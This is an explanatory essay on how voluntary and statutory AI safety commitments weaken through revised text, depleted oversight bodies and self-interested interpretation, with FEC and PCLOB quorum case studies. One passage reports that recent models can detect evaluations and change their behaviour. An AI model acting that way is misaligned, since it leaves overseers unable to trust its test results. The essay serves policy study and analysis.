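# How AI safety commitments erode over time, and the governance designs meant to prevent it

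## What AI safety commitments are and who can change them

AI safety commitments are stated promises by companies or governments to do, or not do, something for the sake of AI safety. For example, a company may promise to test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to hold a model back until certain protections are in place. Most of the well-known promises date from 2023 or later. Companies made nearly all of them voluntarily and usually keep the right to rewrite their own.

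AI companies make their most detailed promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and how it will respond to the results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to an update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, at least twelve companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, and over half of those frameworks had appeared that year.

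The implementing body is the board, committee, team or agency that interprets a commitment and applies it to particular cases. At Anthropic, one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, does much of this work. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

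Erosion is the weakening of a commitment by small steps, whatever the cause. Capture is narrower. It occurs when those whom a rule restrains steer the rule, or the body that implements it, away from its original purpose. An allegation of capture is therefore a claim about who did the steering and why, which the text of a revision rarely settles. In October 2024, for instance, Anthropic extended one of the intervals for its comprehensive model assessments from three months to six. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that the shorter interval had pushed teams towards frequent testing at the expense of better methods. That may well be true, but a company that simply found testing a nuisance might give the same explanation, and readers can't tell which is the case from the log alone.

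Structural enforcement means arrangements that stop the party bound by a rule from changing, ignoring or disabling it on its own. Examples include a regulator that can issue fines and an outside trust that elects a company's directors.

### From the OpenAI Charter to the first statutes

OpenAI made one of the earliest prominent AI safety commitments in its Charter of April 2018. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and did not appoint anyone outside OpenAI to decide when a project met these conditions.

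The White House commitments followed in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They all made the same eight promises. They would have people attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, research the risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. The White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance and no penalty for breaking the promises.

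*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on whether they had kept their promises, based on what they had published by the end of 2024. It split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where a company's own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 54%, or 52% in a version of the paper on the NeurIPS conference site. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

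These scores measure disclosure, though. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it didn't discuss it publicly. Some of the eleven also hardly develop models at all. Still, for most signatories, more than a year after signing, an outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, came up with the idea for such a policy, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) treats Anthropic's as the first.

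At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got sixteen companies to agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, as a few already had, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. As a last resort, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

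That promise is strong on paper, but the preamble, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows signatories' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly. Signatories therefore commit to publishing a framework but not to any particular one, and the text contains no penalty for a company that never publishes one.

Several signatories have not fully kept the pledge. When the deadline arrived, the watchdog group the Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly met every part of it, according to a press release in *Journal of Cyber Policy*, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By December 2025, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Six of the other eight (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and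 Zhipu AI) had published nothing similar. The other two are borderline, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records that IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, though it adds that the problem is not specifically Chinese. Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety.

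Publishing a safety framework is a low bar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, describes commitments so vague that readers struggle to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice that any of its peers already uses would score 54% on the study's scale, three times the median score.

Laws came next. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and its accompanying Code of Practice commits signatories to measurable tiers of risk. In September 2025 California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A large developer that ignores its published framework now breaks the law in California, where previously it risked only embarrassment. New York and Illinois have since passed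 their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

### How an if-then commitment works

Under most frameworks, if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, then the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. Holden Karnofsky called these promises "if-then commitments" in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Part of their appeal is that a company can agree to expensive measures in advance and pay for them only once the danger is real.

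For example, the version of Anthropic's policy in force at the end of 2025 had a capability threshold called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

The developer tests a model to find out whether it has got that far. One suitable test is an uplift trial, in which testers compare how far novices get on a relevant task with the model's help and how far other novices get without it. Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and also tested its knowledge of biology and its ability to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen.

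If the model crosses the threshold, a set of safeguards becomes compulsory, and the developer does not release the model until they are in place. Anthropic calls this set its ASL-3 protections. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), controls on who may use the model without the classifiers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security measures against theft of the weights. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

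Each part of the form leaves room for discretion. "Significantly help" is a matter of degree, so someone must decide how large a gap between the two groups of novices counts. Testers who fail to draw out a model's full ability may wrongly report that it is safe. Some frameworks also lack a part. Of the twelve that METR examined, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework.

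### Four points at which a commitment can weaken

A commitment can weaken through changes to its text, to who sits on the body that implements it, to the judgements those members make, or to the penalty for a breach. Any one of these can be enough to escape an inconvenient rule, so a reform that protects the text may achieve little if the same company still picks the people who interpret it.

Changes to the text are the easiest to see. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the company's outside trust, which is a weaker requirement than getting the trust's consent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since 2023. Other companies have revised their commitments too. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google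 DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again by August 2026.

Whoever fills the seats can change what a rule means in practice without changing its wording. Two unusual organisations affect who fills those seats at the leading companies.

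The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of Anthropic stock and elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. The foundation's board includes the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees decisions about training and releasing models.

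Judgements are harder to monitor, since a company can weaken a commitment by interpreting it in its own favour. Google's framework, for example, provides for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reported this exchange and said of similar disputes that no independent body exists to settle them before a model is released.

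Most of the people who decide how a safety commitment applies work for the company it binds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". At OpenAI, senior leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends ending. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, however, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what other developers' models already pose.

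A company that breaks a voluntary framework faces only the penalties that customers, employees and the press choose to impose. A statute can add fines. The table shows who controls each of the four points, using Anthropic as the example of a company with an independent trust and California's SB 53 as the example of a statute.

| | Voluntary framework | Company with an independent trust (Anthropic) | Statute (SB 53) |
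|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves after consulting the Trust | Legislature writes the duty; company writes its own framework |
| People | Company appoints them | Trust elects most directors; company designates the officer | Company appoints its staff; voters elect the attorney general, who enforces the law |
| Judgements | Company staff and leadership | Officer and board; Trust approves in special cases and can request outside review of risk reports | Company at first; attorney general and courts if there is a dispute |
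| Penalty | Nobody, apart from public opinion | Trust can remove the directors it elects | Courts, when the attorney general sues |

A statute moves more of these powers outside the company than a trust does, but SB 53 still lets companies design their own risk management, while the state checks their claims about it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, arguing that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. Companies can also influence the text of a bill that will bind them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's legislators weakened SB 53 before it became law, after lobbying by the technology industry.

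## Why a rule without enforcement tends to weaken

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the European Union's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices, and treats the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies as the weakest of the six.

Rules can last without enforcement, since people keep plenty of promises that no court would enforce. But economists, political scientists and sociologists have found several reasons why unenforced rules tend to weaken, and those reasons call for different remedies. If a company's incentives change after it makes a promise, someone else may need to hold it to that promise. An outside enforcer won't help much, though, when the problem is that warnings never reach the people in charge and the enforcer has the same poor information.

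### Time inconsistency

Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they can predict that once enough houses are standing, the government will prefer building levees to letting the houses flood. So they build there anyway, and the government ends up building the levees.

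This example comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which showed that the best plan when a promise is made may no longer be the best when it is time to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

In their two-period model, a government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and people respond with actions x₁ and x₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond, and S measures how well society does. People choose x₁ (whether to build) in the light of what they expect π₂ (levees or no levees) to be. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as fixed and picks the π₂ at which

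∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in advance would also count the effect of π₂ on x₁:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The extra term is the value of influencing what people do in the first period. By the second period, people have already acted, so a government free to choose again drops the term.

The policymakers in Kydland and Prescott's model understand the economy and want what the public wants. Kydland and Prescott stress that they need not be "stupid or evil" for the problem to arise. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

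An if-then safety commitment has a similar structure. A company may immediately win over regulators, customers and safety-minded recruits by promising to hold back a dangerous model until it has safeguards. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already enjoyed much of that benefit but has yet to face the downsides of waiting. Outsiders who foresee this will discount the promise from the start, which hurts even a company that meant it.

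The analogy is imperfect because an AI company has its own goals as well as the public's, and because a company that expects to make more promises has a reason to keep its current one. That reason weakens as the value of a single release grows.

Governments do sometimes keep a rule when they have a reason to break it. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but governments honour patents because otherwise fewer people would invent things. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone notices when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggest, for example, that Congress pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. For AI, that delay could be harmful because it would also delay fixing a bad rule.

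### Concentrated interests and capture

Time inconsistency can weaken a rule without any lobbying. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why lobbying tends to favour small groups with a lot at stake.

A safety test might cost one AI company $50 million in delays and save the public $100 million, spread evenly over 100 million people. The test would be worth having, but each person would gain only one dollar from it, which hardly justifies an hour of reading about evaluation methods. People who do nothing would also still benefit if others defended the test. The company, however, could sensibly spend millions to get rid of it.

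George Stigler applied this logic to regulation in 1971, treating it as a product that governments supply and industries buy, for example with campaign contributions and jobs. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains that producers know what is at stake and can organise, while consumers are mostly uninformed and unorganised. Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry".

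Stigler, however, expected industries mostly to want more regulation. According to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, he expected them to seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, control over substitute products and fixed prices. Olson's logic applies both to an AI company that supports expensive licensing because smaller rivals couldn't afford it and to one that cuts back its own testing, but Stigler's theory fits the first better.

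The evidence was also thin. Stigler tested the theory on state truck weight limits and state licensing of occupations, and he admitted that his licensing results were "not robust". He found stricter truck limits in states where railways ran shorter routes and so competed more directly with trucks, which suggested that the railways had secured the limits they wanted. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long rail routes may have fewer people per square mile. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

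Within a few years the United States had begun to deregulate airlines, trucking and natural gas, and had adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. Stigler's theory had not predicted either change. In Sam Peltzman's 1976 version of the theory, regulators seek support from several groups at once, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), Marver Bernstein had earlier described how capture might develop over four stages of a regulatory agency's life: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. In his account, public anger builds until a legislature creates an agency, which starts out zealous but inexperienced. When the public loses interest, the agency settles into a routine and avoids conflict with the companies it deals with every day. In old age it mainly protects them, though a scandal may revive it.

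Bernstein's account suggests that a rule is most at risk some years after the alarm that produced it, when few outsiders are still watching. Company safety frameworks don't fit the cycle he describes well. The company writes the rule and employs the people who apply it, so there may never be an early period of zealous enforcement. The AI offices that governments have set up since 2023 fit better, but they are too new to test the theory.

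### Amoral drift

Even owners who care about social harm may end up with a company that causes it, as Hart and Zingales (2017) explain in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In an example with figures like theirs, a company can make $100 million cleanly, or $150 million while doing $60 million of damage to the environment. Society is $10 million better off with the clean option, and most shareholders might vote for it.

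Suppose the board chooses the clean option, so the company is worth $100 million. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy the shares at a price that values the company at $120 million. If he gets a majority, he will buy out the remaining shareholders at a lower price, which values the company at $110 million. No shareholder owns enough to decide the outcome. A shareholder who sells can buy her shares back for less than she received if the bid fails, and she avoids the lower price if it succeeds. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against the bid. The bidder then switches to the dirty option and makes $30 million.

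Nobody can profit by doing the reverse. A buyer who paid $150 million for the dirty company and cleaned it up would own a company worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call this one-way movement amoral drift.

Hart and Zingales also say that American law has made the drift less serious. Delaware courts now restrict bids that punish shareholders for holding out, and companies have defences that in effect force a bidder to win a vote. Hart and Zingales still expect some drift because many boards believe, mistakenly in their view, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

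*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, credits the law professor Roberto Tallarita with first applying the idea of amoral drift to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately held at the time, so a hostile bidder had no public shareholders to buy out. The chapter argues that the pressure comes from employees and suppliers instead. Both companies had limited ordinary investors' power over the board, but they had also given equity to their staff and to large technology companies. These groups, which the chapter calls "superstakeholders", can cripple an AI company by withdrawing their labour or computing power.

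Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board, which had no shareholders and no duty to raise profits, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had assured them all of jobs. Within days Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees had a lot of money at stake, as a share sale that closed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

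The chapter acknowledges that its account is speculation, and events would have looked much the same if the staff had simply trusted Altman more than the board. Either way, the board had the legal power to dismiss him but couldn't enforce the dismissal. A charter that protects directors from shareholders gives them little protection against pressure from people the company can't replace.

The chapter considers tying equity awards to safety results as one remedy, but it describes two difficulties. Whoever measures safety, usually the board, would have great influence over pay, and the board may itself have drifted from its safety commitments. Some harms might also appear long after a typical three-year award had paid out.

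### Four forms of gradual change

In "A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change" (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish four ways that rules change gradually.

- Displacement replaces an old rule with a new one, as when a company deletes a pledge to pause and writes a weaker pledge in its place.
- Layering adds new provisions to an old rule, as when a framework gains a clause that makes allowance for the risk rivals' models already pose.
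- Drift leaves the text alone while circumstances change its effect, as with OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, which it made before it had investors to repay.
- Conversion keeps the text but gives it a new use or meaning, as Google's critics might say of its decision to treat the updated Deep Think as the older Gemini 3 Pro model.

Mahoney and Thelen predict the form of change from whether someone can block changes to a rule and how much discretion people have in applying it. Where nobody can block a change, they expect displacement if the rule leaves little discretion and conversion if it leaves a lot. Where someone can, they expect layering if the rule leaves little discretion and drift if it leaves a lot.

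Most voluntary safety frameworks let the company change the text and give it plenty of discretion. The theory therefore points to conversion, though displacement is also easy because the company can amend the text so readily. If an outside body could veto amendments but the company kept its discretion, drift would become the main danger. The wording would stay in place, but the company could let its tests fall behind what its models can do.

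### Weakening that nobody intends

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had known since 1981 that flights could damage the O-rings.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found that engineers and managers on the shuttle programme had analysed damage to the booster seals, noted that the shuttle had come back safely and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When later flights showed worse damage, they extended the range of what they accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved believed they were following the rules.

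Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a company will treat each release that doesn't cause a disaster as evidence that it can safely test a little less. The company may document its decisions honestly and thoroughly, but it will justify each one by starting from the last exception rather than the original standard. An auditor who compares each decision only with the previous one may therefore find nothing wrong.

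Vaughan also described structural secrecy, in which an organisation's divisions, reporting lines and procedures keep knowledge from the people who need it, even if nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, doubts can disappear when managers shorten engineers' long reports. The theory predicts that an AI company's safety board may approve a dangerous release in good faith because it has seen only a reassuring summary.

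Giving the board the full reports would help with that problem. But Rost argues that disclosure has limits for the most capable models, because recent ones can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. He thinks even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. When a policy gets in the way, an organisation may keep it on paper and let its staff work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They expected such organisations to avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap between policy and practice.

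Decoupling predicts that the text of a safety framework will stay the same, or even grow more detailed, while practice slackens. This makes erosion hard to measure by reading frameworks, because an industry that took its frameworks seriously and one that ignored them could publish much the same documents.

### How small risks add up

This example uses invented numbers. A company reviews a safety rule once a year, each review has a 10% chance of weakening it, and nothing ever restores it. The rule has a 90% chance of being intact after one review, 81% after two, and about 43% (0.9^8) after eight. If the yearly risk were 5%, the eight-year chance would be about 66%, and at 20% it would be about 17%.

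This assumes a single decision-maker and the same odds at every review. Real odds would vary with competition, public attention and whether a second body had to consent.

Now suppose that each review of a weakened rule has a 10% chance of restoring it. The chance that the rule is at full strength after n reviews becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n. This is 58% after eight reviews, and in the long run it settles at 50% instead of falling to zero. If w is the chance of weakening and r is the chance of restoration, the long-run chance that the rule is at full strength is r/(w + r). With a 30% chance of restoration, it would be 75%.

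So a rule that weakens fairly often can still be at full strength most of the time if someone reliably repairs it. But the chance that it gets through all eight reviews without weakening is still 43%, and that is the figure that matters if a single lapse could cause a catastrophe.

A yearly count of intact rules would not show whether weakened rules were being restored. Suppose instead that no rule is ever restored, but half of all rules never weaken and each of the others has a 20% chance of weakening at each review. The share intact after n reviews is again 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would have to track each rule and record whether each revision weakened or restored it.

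Amoral drift is a reason to expect r to be small, since a bidder can profit from making a clean company dirty but not from the reverse. Bernstein's account suggests that repairs come in bursts after scandals, so a company may go years without restoring any rules and then tighten several at once.

### Telling capture from learning

Observers often blame regulatory capture when regulation disappoints them, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss remark in their book on the subject (Carpenter and Moss, 2013). Most such claims come without a rigorous attempt to establish cause, according to New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter standard, and the article quotes their definition.

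Under that definition, a critic must show that regulation, as written or as applied, shifts away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The shift must be consistent or repeated, so one revision that suits the industry isn't enough. The shift must also result from "the intent and action of the industry itself".

The critic therefore needs some account of the public interest. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking to the statutes Congress has passed. A voluntary AI commitment is often not based on a statute, and the best substitute is probably the purpose the company stated when it adopted the rule. The "action" part of the test is easy to meet, because the company amends its own framework. The dispute will be about whether the change defeated the original purpose and whether the company intended that.

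A company can object that it loosened a rule because it had learned, for example, that the test measured the wrong ability or that the safeguard did nothing. This objection deserves weight. A reply to Stigler in ProMarket argues that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will have good consequences nearly always matter, and recommends studying where those beliefs come from. A change that saved the company money also isn't proof of capture, since the same change can serve both the industry and the public.

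Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations, though no single one would settle the matter.

| Evidence | Suggests learning | Suggests capture |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A finding against the rule came before the proposal to loosen it | The proposal came shortly before a model would have failed the rule |
| Direction | The company also tightens rules when it finds more danger than it expected | Nearly every revision reduces the company's costs |
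| Replacement | A new measure serves the old purpose | The company puts nothing in the rule's place |
| Source of information | People with no stake in the company reach the same view from the same data | The company chose the data and nobody else can check them |
| Internal records | Staff discussed whether the rule reduced risk | Staff discussed release dates and rivals |

Anthropic defended its longer assessment interval by saying it left more time for better methods. That explanation would be more credible if testers had complained before the change that the schedule left too little time for such work, or if the methods improved afterward. It would be much weaker if the methods didn't improve and the old deadline would have delayed a release. Even then, a single change would not meet Carpenter and Moss's requirement of a repeated shift.

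Outsiders rarely see internal records, which are the best evidence of intent, so the standard will miss some real capture. A revision can also be neither capture nor learning, as when engineers slowly get used to a risk, or when a well-meaning executive finds, once the model is ready, that releasing it looks better than keeping the promise.

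## How empty seats disable an oversight body

A company or government can disable a safety rule without changing it by leaving seats empty on the body that applies it. Members resign or reach the end of their terms, whoever appoints replacements delays, and eventually too few members remain to make a valid decision, so nobody can apply the rule.

Suppose a five-member board has a quorum of three, meaning that three members must take part for a decision to count. If one seat expires each year and nobody fills it, the board has three members after two years and can still act. After three years it has two and can't. Trouble may start a year earlier, because when only three members are left, any one of them can stop a meeting by staying away.

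Slow appointments can do much of the same damage. Suppose the appointing party fills every seat, but always two and a half years late. Eventually, each expiry brings the number of empty seats to three, and the board lacks a quorum for six months until a new member joins. It therefore spends half its time unable to act. If every replacement took less than two years, the board would never lose its quorum.

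The effect of a lost quorum depends on what happens when the body cannot act. If a safety committee must approve each new AI model before release, an empty committee blocks every release, so the company has a good reason to fill the seats. If the committee can only object to a release, every release goes ahead when the committee is empty. Enforcement agencies usually have to vote before they can punish anyone, so their vacancies tend to favour the people they regulate.

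### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on money in American federal elections. The president nominates its six members and the Senate confirms them. At least four members must agree before the FEC can make policy or take enforcement action (Garrett 2023, *Federal Election Commission*).

The commission has lacked a quorum before. Retirements and Senate inaction left it without one for 262 days in 2019 and 2020, according to AllSides' *The FEC is back, but challenges await the divided commission* (2020). The Senate restored the quorum by confirming a fourth commissioner in May 2020, but another commissioner left that summer, and the commission again lacked a quorum until December.

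The current gap has lasted more than twice as long as the 262-day one. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) recounts that one Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice-president, and President Trump dismissed the Democratic chair, Ellen Weintraub, a few weeks later. A second Republican resigned at the end of April, so the commission lost its quorum. A third left in October, leaving two commissioners, both Democrats.

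Staff still publish campaigns' financial reports, answer questions and accept complaints. But the commission can't resolve enforcement cases, write rules, give formal legal advice or fight most lawsuits, its chair explained in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026). In July 2026, two members of Congress asked the commission to help stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. Broussard replied that the commission "cannot proceed".

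In the 12 months before the gap, the commission closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties, according to CBS News. It has resolved no cases and imposed no penalties since then, and its backlog grew from 154 cases to 307 in one year. At the old pace, it would need about 20 months to clear that backlog even if no new complaints arrived.

Some cases will expire before the commission can act on them, so a temporary vacancy can let some offenders escape civil penalties permanently. The commission has five years to seek these penalties in court, and 95 cases are approaching that limit, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays American and British press reports.

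Empty seats may also encourage new offences. Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs a group that wants stricter enforcement, told CBS News that campaigns were pushing the boundaries more than they otherwise would. This was his impression, and he gave no count. He also said that the commission rarely acted quickly on complaints even when it had all its members.

Trump and the Senate share responsibility for the delay. The commission's leaders expected a fairly short stoppage, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026), but Trump nominated nobody for more than nine months, until he named two Republicans on 11 February 2026. NOTUS (2026) calculated that the Senate had taken a median of 91 days to confirm FEC nominees over the previous 25 years, whereas these two waited 293 days just for a committee vote.

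Each party blamed the other. In a letter published by Senator Padilla's office (2026), Democratic senators complained that the White House had not acted on the candidate their leader had put forward. After the midterms, with Democrats about to take control of the Senate, former Republican commissioners warned that the new majority could block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, 2026, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*).

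The committee approved both nominees on 1 December 2026. The full Senate had not yet voted when *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the committee's approval the next day. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have two Republicans and two Democrats. That would restore its quorum, but any one member would be able to block a decision that needs four votes.

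A pending complaint alleges that Trump illegally controls MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Republicans. The group denies any impropriety. The complaint dates from September 2026, so it can't explain why he was slow to nominate anyone the year before, though a president has an obvious interest in weakening a body that might rule against him.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

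The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews American counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. It has five seats and needs three members to conduct business.

It too has a history of vacancies. In 2011, FAS noted that President Obama had nominated only two people to the empty board, too few for a quorum even if the Senate confirmed both. In 2017, members hurried to finish several classified reports before departures left them without a quorum, according to The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017).

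The latest gap began on 27 January 2025, when Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) reported. A Republican seat was already empty, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Ed Felten, sued. A district judge ordered their reinstatement, but an appeals panel suspended the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the panel thought the government would probably win because the board's statute doesn't clearly limit the president's power to dismiss members. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the two men's lawyer was still arguing the appeal in November 2026. Williams remained the only member that autumn.

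PCLOB has no queue of cases, so the effect of its empty seats is harder to measure than at the FEC. It has also kept publishing, including a 2026 staff report which concluded that Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, was among the country's most valuable tools against foreign threats. Senator Ron Wyden told people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson replied that the board had adopted rules for staff reports in October 2024, while it still had a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

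The rules may be proper, but a staff report can't show what a full board would have decided. In 2023 the board's three Democrats recommended requiring court approval for searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications, and the two Republicans, including Williams, disagreed. Staff reports can still be critical of the agencies. A later one, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and clarity.

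The vacancies also affect an international agreement. LeBlanc told Just Security that European assurances about the safety of personal data sent to the United States relied substantially on PCLOB's independent reporting.

### Ways to keep a depleted body working

A holdover clause lets a member stay after her term ends until a successor takes office. In the five-seat example, it would keep all five members in place as long as they were willing to serve. The FEC has such a clause, which is how Weintraub could serve from 2002 to 2025 even though terms last six years.

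But holdover clauses only keep seats filled when terms expire. The FEC's four vacancies came from three resignations and a dismissal, and PCLOB lost its quorum through dismissals. In July 2026 the Election Assistance Commission, which advises American states on running elections, lost its last three members through two dismissals and a resignation, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. A member serving on an expired term also knows that the appointing party can replace her whenever she casts an unwelcome vote.

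An acting official fills a vacant post temporarily, which can let the appointing party avoid outside approval for a while. This works best for an agency with a single head. In June 2026, for example, the cancellation of a nominee's Senate hearing meant that Bill Pulte would start as acting director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill*).

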